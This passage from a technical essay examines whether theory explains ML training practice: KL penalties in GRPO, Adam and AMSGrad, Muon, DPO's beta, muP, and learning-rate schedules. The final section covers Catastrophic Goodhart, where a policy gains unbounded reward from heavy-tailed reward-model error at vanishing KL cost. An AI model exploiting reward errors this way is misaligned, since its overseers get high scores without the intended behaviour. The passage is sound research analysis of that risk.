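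There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The experiments used RLOO, a simpler algorithm than GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. They also used the same $\beta$ for every version. Once the policy has drifted, K3 in the loss pulls it back more strongly than the correct penalty does, and Shah and colleagues found that larger values of $\beta$ hurt performance. Part of the gap may therefore come from a stronger penalty that a smaller $\beta$ would have offset. Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which slightly outdated copies of the policy write the responses. None of the four versions has a correct gradient in that setting, yet K1 in the reward still performed best. They say their measurements don't explain the difference in performance.

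DeepSeek (2025) corrected the penalty's gradient in DeepSeek-V3.2 by multiplying K3 by $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the response. When the two policies are the same, this ratio equals 1, so the penalty's value doesn't change, but the ratio's gradient supplies the missing term. DeepSeek was concerned about tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a token probability 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001. If the policy produces that token, the old gradient pushes its probability up with a weight of 499, compared with 6.2 after the correction. DeepSeek credits the change with making training more stable, but reports no figures for this change alone.

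A third estimator, K2, is half the square of $\log u$. Unlike K3, it has a biased value but the correct gradient when used in the loss. At $p$ = 0.9 it averages 0.28, while the true divergence is 0.37. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares the three estimators in the loss for diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually filling in a whole passage. K3 caused severe instability, K1 failed to keep the policy from drifting, and only K2 led to good training. That work applies the estimator to whole sequences, where the ratio $u$ can become enormous, so it's not surprising that K3 did worse there than it did for Shah and colleagues.

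Most users have not adopted any of these repairs. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about this kind of training, nearly every GRPO implementation still uses K3 in the loss without the correction. It recommends moving the penalty to the reward until libraries include the correction. It also warns that the same recipe gives different numbers in different libraries because they average the loss over tokens differently. The line-by-line comparison therefore has to use the particular library someone runs.

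The advice to move the penalty to the reward can fail for GRPO itself. When Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on three Qwen3 models in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, training collapsed on all three. They attribute the collapse to the division by the standard deviation. Suppose every response in a group is correct. Normally all the advantages would be zero. With the penalty in the reward, only the penalty differs between responses, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\beta$, so even a tiny penalty produces full-sized advantages.

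Yao and colleagues also point out a problem that DeepSeek's correction does not fix. An early token affects all the text that follows, and therefore the penalties on later tokens, but a penalty in the loss omits this effect even when the data is perfectly fresh. Their repair computes GRPO's advantage from the rewards alone, then subtracts $\beta$ times the sum of K1 from the current token to the end of the response. With this change, the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, solved 45.2% of AIME 2025 competition problems at least once in 16 attempts, up from 22.0% with the usual penalty in the loss. On the 4-billion-parameter model the share fell from 50.9% to 42.2%, though scores on some other benchmarks improved.

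Bringing GRPO closer to its theory has helped more often than it has hurt. This is evidence that the KL-regularized objective is worth optimizing. It does not show that the Bayesian interpretation explains why the penalty works, because a correct gradient would also help if the penalty only stopped the policy from exploiting errors in the reward.

### Adam's proof and AMSGrad

Adam's faulty convergence proof hid a real problem in how the optimizer scales its steps. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of $v$, a decaying average of its squared gradients:

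$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

Because the average decays, a large gradient's effect on it fades and Adam's steps grow again. This can move a parameter in the wrong direction. For example, if a parameter's gradient is 3 on every third step and −1 on the two steps in between, the gradients add up to 1 over each cycle, so the parameter should decrease. But Adam shrinks the rare large gradient the most, even though it carries the most information. Without momentum and with $\beta_2$ = 0.1, Adam settles into a cycle of steps that are −1.05, +0.76 and +0.97 times the step size, and the parameter increases.

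Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018) proved in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that this can happen in general. For any constant $\beta_1$ (the momentum setting) and $\beta_2$ with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, which includes the usual defaults, there is a convex problem with random gradients on which Adam does not converge to the best solution. They proposed AMSGrad as a repair, which divides by the largest $v$ so far instead of the current one. In the example above, AMSGrad's steps are −1.05, +0.35 and +0.35, so the parameter moves in the right direction.

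The paper that introduced AMSGrad won one of three best-paper awards at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, according to the review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022). The review also notes that AMSGrad's proof needs $\beta_1$ to shrink over time, but people typically keep it constant. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that AMSGrad's proof was also flawed, because it treated hyperparameters as equal when they were not. They supplied a new proof and another variant, AdamX.

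These proofs cover only convex problems. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple nonconvex problem on which AMSGrad can converge to a local maximum of the loss.

AMSGrad never replaced Adam. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) judges that Adam is still more widely used, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees. In PyTorch, AMSGrad is an option for Adam that is off by default. The convergence problem AMSGrad was designed to fix also inspired other optimizers, including Yogi and AdaBound.

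Later work suggests that whether the original Adam converges depends on the data and the settings. The 2018 theorem fixes the settings first and then constructs a problem on which Adam fails, so it doesn't rule out that every problem has some settings that work. Reddi, Kale and Kumar themselves remarked that users would have to choose settings to suit the problem. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* describes a newer result that, for a simple class of bowl-shaped problems with random data, Adam reaches the true minimum if and only if the data distribution is symmetric. Another result it describes maps the settings for which Adam converges steadily, suffers sudden spikes or oscillates on certain very flat functions.

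Adam stayed popular after its proof was found to be flawed and after AMSGrad, a version with a better proof, became available. This suggests that users relied on Adam's results rather than the theorem. It is weaker evidence than a controlled repair experiment, because people may stay with Adam out of habit, or because they already have good settings for it, even if AMSGrad would do slightly better on their problem. AMSGrad's low adoption shows that any benefit was too small or too inconsistent to change what most people do.

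### Muon on functions with kinks

A function is Lipschitz if its slope never exceeds some fixed limit, and smooth if its slope changes gradually. The absolute value $|x|$ is Lipschitz but not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The theory of convex Lipschitz functions has been unusually productive in deep learning. It led to AdaGrad, an ancestor of Adam, and to Shampoo's convergence proof. More recently, it has predicted surprisingly well how the loss changes as large models train. These successes made it a natural place to look for an explanation of Muon.

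Parshakova, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions*, proved that Muon can fail on this class. Their main counterexample uses only two entries of the weight matrix:

$$f(W) = c\,|W_{11} + W_{22}| + |W_{11} - W_{22}|, \qquad 0 < c < 1.$$

The minimum of $f$ is 0, where both entries are 0. Let $c$ = 0.1 and start with $W_{11}$ = 3 and $W_{22}$ = 1. The gradient for the two entries is (1.1, −0.9). Ordinary gradient descent with step size $\eta$ moves them by −1.1$\eta$ and +0.9$\eta$, so their sum falls by 0.2$\eta$. But orthogonalizing a diagonal matrix replaces each nonzero entry with its sign, which discards the difference in size between 1.1 and 0.9. Muon without momentum therefore moves the entries by −$\eta$ and +$\eta$, and the sum stays at 4. When $W_{11}$ drops below $W_{22}$, the two signs swap and the sum still doesn't change. Unless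 a step makes the two entries exactly equal, $f$ never falls below 0.4, however small the steps become.

Momentum doesn't remove the problem. With a momentum factor of 0.9 and suitable values of $c$ and the starting point, Parshakova and colleagues ran Muon for 5,000 steps and the sum never moved from 2. One of their proofs covers every fixed momentum factor, but only for certain starting points and for step sizes chosen in advance. Another covers almost every starting point, but only for momentum factors below 0.5, and people normally use about 0.95. *Nonsmooth Optimization via Orthogonalized Momentum* (Lai, Lin and Zhang, 2026) closes this gap by modifying the function. For every fixed momentum factor below 1, it constructs a convex Lipschitz function on which Muon fails from almost every starting point.

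#### Error feedback

The repair that Parshakova and colleagues tested is error feedback, a technique from distributed training, where computers exchange compressed gradients. The optimizer remembers whatever the compression threw away and adds it back at the next step. With momentum $M_t$ and a stored error $E_t$, the update is

$$P_t = E_t + \lambda_t M_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \mathcal{C}(P_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = P_t - \mathcal{C}(P_t).$$

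Here $\lambda_t$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{C}(P)$ is the orthogonalized version of $P$ multiplied by the average of $P$'s singular values. If $W$ is a 2-by-2 matrix, compressing the gradient (1.1, −0.9) gives (1, −1) and leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1). These errors build up until they change the direction of a step, and then the sum starts to fall. Parshakova and colleagues proved that the repaired method converges on all convex functions with bounded gradients, at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps.

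They then tried error feedback on two real networks, an image classifier with 36 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10 and a language model with 206 million parameters, similar to nanoGPT, trained on web text. They added it to MuonMax, a variant of Muon whose steps grow with the size of the momentum, and tuned the hyperparameters both with and without it. The table gives the loss on held-out data, so lower is better.

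| Task | Muon | MuonMax | MuonMax with error feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.287 | 0.265 | 0.388 |
| Language model | 3.01 | 3.27 | 3.43 |

The last two columns show that the repair made results worse on both tasks. On CIFAR-10 the loss rose by almost half. These figures come from the best runs in each search, with no measure of variation between repeated runs, so the smaller gap on the language model is less certain. The experiment also doesn't test adding error feedback to ordinary Muon, which did best of the three on the language task.

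Parshakova and colleagues conclude that convex Lipschitz theory is the wrong way to understand Muon. If getting stuck at kinks limited Muon in practice, a method that can't get stuck there should have done better. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the repair, error feedback, doing no other harm. Error feedback changes the direction of every step, including steps where Muon had no difficulty, and it can apply corrections based on outdated gradients.

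#### Other ways to close the gap

Lai and colleagues found a different fix, which keeps the orthogonalization and changes the momentum. If the momentum factor rises toward 1 as the step size shrinks toward 0, Muon converges even on many nonconvex functions with kinks, provided that the weights stay bounded. So orthogonalization alone does not cause the failure. They also designed MAGD, which mixes Muon's step with an ordinary gradient step and gives more weight to whichever has been making more progress. They report that it outperforms Muon on several tasks, and recommend it as a practical alternative for image classification and language model training.

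If that holds up, one repair for kinks makes training worse and another makes it better. The two results are compatible, and together they show why a single failed repair is weak evidence against a theory. MAGD's success is also ambiguous, because a mixture of two good optimizers might do well for reasons unrelated to kinks.

The line-by-line comparison also shows that the counterexamples assume exact orthogonalization, while the code runs only a few Newton–Schulz steps. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Muon with Finite Newton–Schulz*, show that this difference can help, though most theorists have either ignored it or treated it as an error that can only weaken the guarantee. Exact orthogonalization is discontinuous because a singular value just above zero jumps to 1. Five steps of the iteration they analyze turn a singular value of 0.01 into about 0.23, so a tiny change in the momentum no longer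 causes a full-sized step. They prove that, with this smoothing, a version of Muon finds approximately stationary points (where the gradient, averaged over a small neighborhood, is close to zero) even on nonconvex functions with kinks.

In this case, the idealized algorithm may be flawed, and the approximation in the code may fix the flaw. However, Li and Tsuchiya also analyze an algorithm that differs from the one people run. Theirs divides the momentum by a fixed bound instead of its current size and measures gradients at random points between successive weights.

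#### The theories that survive

Error feedback tested only whether convex Lipschitz functions are a good model of the losses on which Muon succeeds. The update can still be correctly derived as steepest descent under the spectral norm, and the convergence proofs that assume smoothness are unaffected. *Improved Convergence Rates of Muon Optimizer for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) contains one such proof, which bounds the smallest gradient during Muon training. Parts of the bound grow with $L$, which measures how abruptly the gradient can change. The counterexample has a kink, where no finite $L$ exists, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

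Parshakova and colleagues suggest that smoothness is the most plausible source of Muon's success. Their experiment gives only indirect support, since it removed a rival explanation without testing smoothness itself. Many networks also aren't strictly smooth. The image classifier in the experiment belongs to a family that normally uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and so have a kink at zero.

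## Whether the theory constrains the hyperparameters

If a theoretical justification is consistent with every value of a hyperparameter, no tuning result can count against it, and it can't help anyone choose a value.

Many convergence theorems do not constrain the step size in practice. A typical one holds for any step size below a limit that depends on how abruptly the gradient can change, and nobody can measure that limit for a large network. A defender of the theorem can therefore explain either outcome, by saying that the step size must have been too large if training diverged or small enough if it converged.

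For any one hyperparameter, a theory can do one of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. Silent: the hyperparameter does not appear in the theory.
2. Named: the hyperparameter appears and has a meaning, but any value is allowed.
3. Related: the theory ties the hyperparameter to another setting, or to a known quantity such as the size of the network, so that one tuned value determines others.
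4. Fixed: the theory gives the value, and there is nothing left to tune. The theory of trust-region methods, which limit how far each update may change a policy, does this for a penalty coefficient, though practitioners don't use the value.

The evaluator first lists every setting in the released code, including options the paper never discusses, and marks each one as silent, named, related or fixed. The evaluator then collects the values users choose from configuration files and the appendices of later papers, and compares them with what the theory allows. Values from users who searched widely are the best evidence, because a value copied from the theory would match it anyway.

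### The derivation of DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived its loss from the KL-regularized objective of RLHF. They began with the formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ that also underlies the Bayesian account of the KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

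$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

This is not yet usable, because computing $Z(x)$, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, would require a sum over every possible completion. The derivation also needs a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, takes the probability that a labeler prefers completion $y_w$ to completion $y_l$ to be

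$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A completion whose reward is higher by 1 therefore wins 73% of the time. Only the difference in reward matters, and both completions answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels when the first formula goes into the second. What remains is a preference probability that depends on the policy and not on any reward. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and makes the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

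$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big].$$

The log-ratio $h_w$ is the preferred completion's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $h_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected completion.

$\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, as it does in RLHF. Suppose labelers prefer one completion to another 73% of the time. Compared with the reference model, the best policy multiplies the odds of the preferred completion over the other by 2.7 if $\beta$ = 1, and by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, if $\beta$ = 0.1.

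The theory very probably led to this method. The loss would be hard to guess without the derivation, and the paper's statement of contributions credits Rafailov with deriving the loss and Eric Mitchell with writing the first implementation. But the derivation determines few of the settings the paper lists.

| Setting | Value in the 2023 paper | Status in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.1 (0.5 for summarizing forum posts) | Named |
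| Reference model | Usually the fine-tuned model from before preference training | Named |
| Combining the log-ratios of a completion's tokens | Sum | Fixed |
| Learning rate (step size) | One millionth | Silent |
| Warmup | 150 steps | Silent |
| Batch size | 64 | Silent |
| Optimizer | RMSprop | Silent |

The sum is fixed because a completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum.

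The theory could not have fixed $\beta$ without more information about the labelers. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, notes that DPO's $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the reference model, divided by the amount of noise in the labelers' choices. The usual derivation sets that noise to 1.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that the best value depends strongly on how reliable the labelers' feedback is, so no single value suits all realistic data.

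### How users set β

Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned $\beta$ and presented DPO as needing virtually no tuning. In a later sweep reported in *LSC-DPO* (2026), a DPO-trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, was 19.2% with $\beta$ = 0.01, 8.7% with $\beta$ = 0.1 and 6.6% with $\beta$ = 0.8, after correcting for answer length. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, searched a dense grid of settings and found that good ones do not carry over from one dataset to another. The derivation is compatible with all of these results, so it leaves much of the choice of hyperparameters open.

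Some developers have also changed what $\beta$ means. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) used $\beta$ = 0.1 for the Tülu 2 models, while *Tulu 3* (2024) used 5. In between, the developers had switched to length-normalized DPO, which divides each completion's log-ratio by its number of tokens, $|y|$. It was the only version they tried that improved on their starting model overall. *Olmo 3* (2025) also uses 5 in all three of its recipes, and its developers tuned the learning rate and the amount of data but not $\beta$. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses 5 too, and gives the usual reason for normalizing by length: a summed log-ratio grows with length, so the gap between two completions partly reflects their lengths rather than their quality.

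The derivation fixes only one setting in the table, and length normalization overrides it. Length normalization multiplies the log-ratio by $\beta/|y|$ instead of $\beta$, so $\beta = 5$ acts like 0.1 for a completion of 50 tokens and like 0.01 for one of 500. If the preferred completion has 100 tokens and the other has 400, the multipliers are 0.05 and 0.0125. The derivation fails when the two multipliers differ, because the $\log Z(x)$ terms no longer cancel.

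Length normalization changed the DPO objective, but some descriptions of $\beta$ have stayed the same. The Tülu 3 settings still label it the "KL penalty coefficient", and *Olmo 3* still describes it as acting through an implicit KL penalty. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls the DPO objective inherently length-normalized, which the original is not. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is more careful, treating the normalized $\beta$ as a separate coefficient and warning that calibrating it numerically against the original does not make the two equally strong KL penalties.

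It's unclear whether departing from the derivation hurts performance. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that length normalization hurt a DPO variant on two benchmarks, even after its developers raised $\beta$ to 2 to compensate. They suspect the cause is the departure from the original objective, but Tülu 3's developers found that length normalization helped.

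Even in the original loss, lowering $\beta$ does not always let the policy drift further, as the derivation implies it should. Kruzhilov points out that $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two log-ratios in the loss, the gradient with respect to $\Delta$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is $\beta/2$ at the start of training. So with a fixed learning rate, cutting $\beta$ by a factor of ten makes the first steps ten times smaller.

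Suppose that training effectively stops once this gradient falls below some threshold $\tau$. Then the gap ends at

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

if $\beta$ is more than $2\tau$, and otherwise never moves from zero. With $\tau$ = 0.0006, the gap would reach 275 for $\beta$ = 0.01 and 424 for $\beta$ = 0.002, but stay at zero for $\beta$ = 0.001. Kruzhilov's experiments on a model with 4 billion parameters followed this pattern. The final KL divergence was 0.54 per token at $\beta$ = 0.01 and 0.83 at 0.002, and at very small values the policy hardly moved. The experiments used plain gradient descent, and $\tau$ was estimated from the same runs. Optimizers such as AdamW partly hide the effect by rescaling each step.

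This may be why some users reverse the meaning of $\beta$. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger $\beta$ as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, but in the derivation a larger $\beta$ pulls the model more strongly toward the reference model.

### How muP scales the learning rate with width

The maximal update parametrization (muP) is a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate and other settings as a network gets wider, meaning that each layer has more inputs. The rules are meant to make a training step change a layer's outputs by about the same amount at any width.

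One output of a layer with $C$ inputs is $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where each input is about 1 in size. At the start of training the weights are random and unrelated to the inputs, so the terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel. The sum therefore grows only as $\sqrt{C}$, and initial weights of about $1/\sqrt{C}$ keep the output about 1 in size.

The terms in an update do not cancel in this way. With a single training example, the gradient for $w_i$ is proportional to $x_i$, so the changes line up with the inputs and every term $\Delta w_i x_i$ has the same sign. Adam makes each $\Delta w_i$ roughly as large as the learning rate $\eta$, so the output changes by about $\eta C$. If the width grows by a factor of $m$, keeping that change constant requires

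$$\eta_{\text{wide}} = \frac{\eta_{\text{narrow}}}{m}.$$

For example, suppose a learning rate of 0.004 works best at width 128. One step changes an output by about 128 × 0.004, or 0.51. At width 2,048, the same learning rate would change it by 8.2, which is much larger than the output. Here $m$ is 16, so muP divides the learning rate by 16 to get 0.00025, and the change is 0.51 again.

muP relates the learning rate to the network's width but doesn't fix its value, since someone still has to tune it on a narrow network. The best learning rate for a wide network could easily have differed from the one muP predicts. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested the rule in work dated 2021 by tuning small networks and using the same settings on much larger ones. One of these was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, which outperformed the published model of that size. Many developers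 of large language models have since used variants of muP.

Several groups then noticed that learning rates transfer well only with a particular kind of weight decay. At every step, the common version of AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, which is the learning rate $\eta$ times a decay strength $\lambda$. Standard scaling divides $\eta$ by $m$ and leaves $\lambda$ alone. Independent scaling also multiplies $\lambda$ by $m$, which keeps $\eta\lambda$ constant.

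Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, explained why this matters. Weight decay shrinks the weights while updates enlarge them, and eventually the two balance. From then on, the size of an update relative to the weights is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 for the narrow network in the example, $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0004. Standard scaling reduces this product to 0.000025 in the wide network, so relative updates are a quarter as large, as muP prescribes. Independent scaling raises $\lambda$ to 1.6, which keeps the product at 0.0004 and relative updates equal at both widths. Independent scaling, the version that works in practice, therefore contradicts muP for most of training.

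The derivation assumes that updates line up with the inputs much better than the weights do, by a factor that grows with $\sqrt{C}$. In measurements on Llama-style language models, this was true only briefly before the factor fell to about 1 at every width. Each batch held about a million tokens, far more than the width, so the change in the output for any one token came largely from the gradients of other tokens, which are not aligned with that token. Once the factor had fallen, equal relative updates became the right choice.

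Kosson and colleagues conclude that muP helps mainly by making the first steps smaller, as a warmup does. To test this, they replaced muP's scaling with an explicit exponential learning-rate warmup. Learning rates again transferred well, though the warmup could need tuning and training was less stable at high learning rates. A longer linear warmup worked less well. Their study covers only AdamW, and they expect optimizers such as Muon to behave differently.

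muP thus gives useful guidance when users add the rule for weight decay, but its explanation holds only early in training. Kosson and colleagues could discover this because muP makes a definite claim about how settings should change. The derivation of DPO makes no comparable claim about the best $\beta$.

### Convex theory and learning-rate schedules

A learning-rate schedule sets how the learning rate changes during training. The cosine schedule lowers it along half a cosine wave. The warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant after warmup and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown, during which the loss drops sharply. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that such schedules came almost exclusively from experiments.

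In 2023, Aaron Defazio and colleagues published a bound for plain gradient descent on convex functions. Schaipp and colleagues calculated it for both schedules, and the resulting curves closely resembled the loss curves of real language models, including the sharp drop. So far this is a retrofitted justification, and it shows some signs of shaping. The resemblance depends on the choice of bound, because a more standard bound, on the best point reached during training, gives curves that do not resemble the real ones.

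They then used the theory to choose settings. The bound on the final error has the form

$$\frac{\mathcal{T}_1}{\gamma} + \gamma\,\mathcal{T}_2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the base learning rate, which multiplies the whole schedule. $\mathcal{T}_1$ grows with the square of $D$, the distance from the starting point to the solution, and $\mathcal{T}_2$ with the square of $G$, the size of the gradients. The bound is lowest at $\gamma^* = \sqrt{\mathcal{T}_1/\mathcal{T}_2}$, which equals $D/G$ times a number that depends only on the schedule. Nobody knows $D$ or $G$ for a real network, so the theory cannot fix $\gamma$. But $D/G$ cancels when one compares two schedules, so a learning rate tuned for one schedule determines the best learning rate for the other.

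The first application was to extend a finished training run. The best learning rate falls as a run gets longer, so the old rate is too high for the extended run. For a schedule with a 20% cooldown, the theory gives a learning-rate multiplier for the added part of the run: 0.525 if the total length doubles and 0.375 if it quadruples. Schaipp and colleagues tried this on models with 124 million and 210 million parameters, extending runs of 50,000 steps to 100,000 and 200,000. The loss was about 0.01 lower than with the old learning rate. Getting the same improvement by training longer would have taken about 6% more steps for the doubled run and 7.25% more for the quadrupled one.

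The second change replaced a 20% cooldown with a schedule that decays throughout training. According to the theory, the learning rate should then be multiplied by $e^{0.7}$, or about 2, and the best multiplier in a sweep on the smaller model was almost exactly the same. The new schedule reached a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown.

These gains are small, but a factor such as 0.525 is a real prediction because the theory supplied it before the experiment. The theory describes plain gradient descent on convex functions, while the experiments used AdamW on non-convex models, and Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why the theory and experiments agree. Similar convex theory seems to describe Muon poorly, so such theory can evidently be useful for choosing schedules but misleading for choosing an optimizer.

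### Adam's two momentum constants

Adam's constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, which are unrelated to DPO's $\beta$, set how quickly its running averages of past gradients and their squares decay. The usual defaults are 0.9 and 0.999, though developers of language models often lower $\beta_2$ to 0.95.

Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, trained more than 1,300 language models to compare Adam with simpler optimizers. They found that setting Adam's two constants equal ($\beta_1 = \beta_2$) nearly always gave close to the best result. In tests at several batch sizes, perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token) with equal constants was never more than 0.3 above that of the best setting tried. Replacing Adam with an optimizer that uses only the sign of the momentum raised perplexity by as much as 1.37. Among 44 larger models (about 400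 million parameters), the common choice of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$ was clearly worse than equal constants.

They then looked for a theory of this case, and say that the finding "serves as a basis for our theory". When the constants are equal, Adam's step for each parameter, before multiplying by the learning rate, is

$$\frac{\text{sign}(m)}{\sqrt{1 + s^2/m^2}},$$

where $m$ is a running estimate of the average gradient and $s^2$ a running estimate of its variance. If recent gradients agree, the step has its full size of 1. If the noise is as large as the signal, it shrinks to 0.71. Orvieto and Gower proved that Adam's update has this kind of form only when the constants are equal.

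The theory requires the two constants to be equal, which leaves users with one number to tune instead of two. The derivation sets their common value to $1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ expresses how much the estimates should resist change. But the theory doesn't fix $\lambda$, so a user who wants a value of 0.95 can choose $\lambda \approx 0.053$.

The theorem also doesn't show that equal constants should train better, only that they make the update easier to interpret. Orvieto and Gower add that the theorem doesn't explain why Adam divides one estimate by the other, and that the best constants may differ slightly from each other at small batch sizes.

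Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, offer a different account, in which unequal constants make Adam's two averages respond to a change in the gradient at different speeds. Suppose a gradient has been 1 for a long time and suddenly falls to 0.5. Twenty steps later, Adam with 0.9 and 0.999 takes steps of 0.57 times the learning rate, because the average of squared gradients has hardly changed. With both constants at 0.95, the steps are 0.94 times the learning rate. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues proved that the part of the update caused by this mismatch is zero exactly when the constants are equal. They also found that equal constants typically gave smoother training across six tasks, but they do not claim a general link to better models. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) describes a third account, in which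 equal constants make Adam insensitive, to a first approximation, to changes in the scale of the gradients.

### Where this test misleads

The theories of schedules and of Adam's constants came after the practices they describe, but they constrain hyperparameters more tightly than the derivation of DPO, which came before the method. How tightly a theory constrains hyperparameters is therefore good evidence of whether it can guide users, but poor evidence of whether it led to the method.

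The most serious error comes from constants that someone tuned first and derived afterwards. Orvieto and Gower openly report that their sweep came before their theorem. If they had put the theorem first and presented the sweep as confirmation, the equality of the two constants would have looked like a successful prediction, and readers could have discovered otherwise only by checking the dates. Several groups were already using 0.95 for both constants. A tester should therefore give more weight to values derived from the theory before anyone had searched for them, such as the factor of 0.525. A tester should also count the free quantities in the derivation. If there is an adjustable number for every setting the derivation is supposed to determine, like the $\lambda$ behind Adam's common value, the settings are still unconstrained.

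A theory's agreement with the best tuned value also means little when the setting hardly affects performance. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that $\beta$ = 0.2 worked best for teaching a small model to recognize paraphrases, but that other values did almost as well. That result would lend little support to a theory that had predicted 0.2, because a theory that predicted one of the other values would have fit nearly as well. The tester needs the whole tuning curve to judge this, but papers often report only the best value.

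A correct theory can also leave a setting open because the best value depends on facts outside the theory. The right $\beta$ for DPO depends on how consistent the labelers are, which can't be derived in advance. In such cases, a useful test is whether the theory specifies what to measure. Kruzhilov's version partly does this, because it separates the penalty for drift from the noise in the labels, which someone could estimate by asking several people to judge the same pairs.

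## Whether the theory predicts when the method fails

A theory that does not specify a hyperparameter's value can still predict when a method will fail. Such predictions are a good test of a justification because an author can fit a derivation to a method's known successes, but not to a failure that nobody has seen yet.

A predicted failure is strong evidence for a theory if it meets four conditions:

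1. The failure follows from the theory, usually because one of the theory's assumptions is false. It isn't enough that a proof no longer applies, since the method may work anyway. Someone has to derive what goes wrong.
2. The prediction is specific. It names a condition that people can measure and describes what will happen.
3. Someone stated the prediction before anyone saw the failure.
4. The failure would be surprising if the theory were false. Almost every method gets worse when half the labels are wrong, so a theory earns little credit for predicting that.

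An explanation devised after a failure has been seen may be correct, but it has the same weakness as a retrofitted justification. It is more convincing if it also implies a different failure that nobody has looked for.

To run the test, the evaluator lists the derivation's assumptions and works out what would go wrong if each were false. The evaluator then finds when each prediction was first stated and when each failure was first reported, and compares cases where the assumption holds with cases where it doesn't. The best evidence is an experiment that changes only whether the assumption holds. A prediction that a method will not fail also counts, if there was some reason to expect failure.

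### The KL penalty and heavy-tailed errors

Ziegler's group used the KL penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when the penalty can do this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the reward as the sum of an output's true utility and an error.

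The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$, as it does under a power law such as $t^{-3}$. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

Suppose that the reference model produces outputs with a reward above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Consider a policy that behaves like the reference model, except that it produces those outputs with probability $t^{-1/2}$. They contribute at least $t \times t^{-1/2} = \sqrt{t}$ to the expected reward, which grows without limit as $t$ increases. The KL divergence from the reference model is roughly

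$$t^{-1/2}\,\ln\frac{t^{-1/2}}{t^{-3}} = \frac{2.5\,\ln t}{\sqrt{t}},$$

which shrinks to zero. If the tail is $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence is roughly $\sqrt{t}$, so it grows as fast as the reward.

| $t$ | Probability of the high-reward outputs | Expected reward from them | KL divergence, power-law tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | At least 100 | 0.22 | 100 |
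| 1 million | 0.001 | At least 1,000 | 0.034 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | At least 10,000 | 0.0045 | 10,000 |

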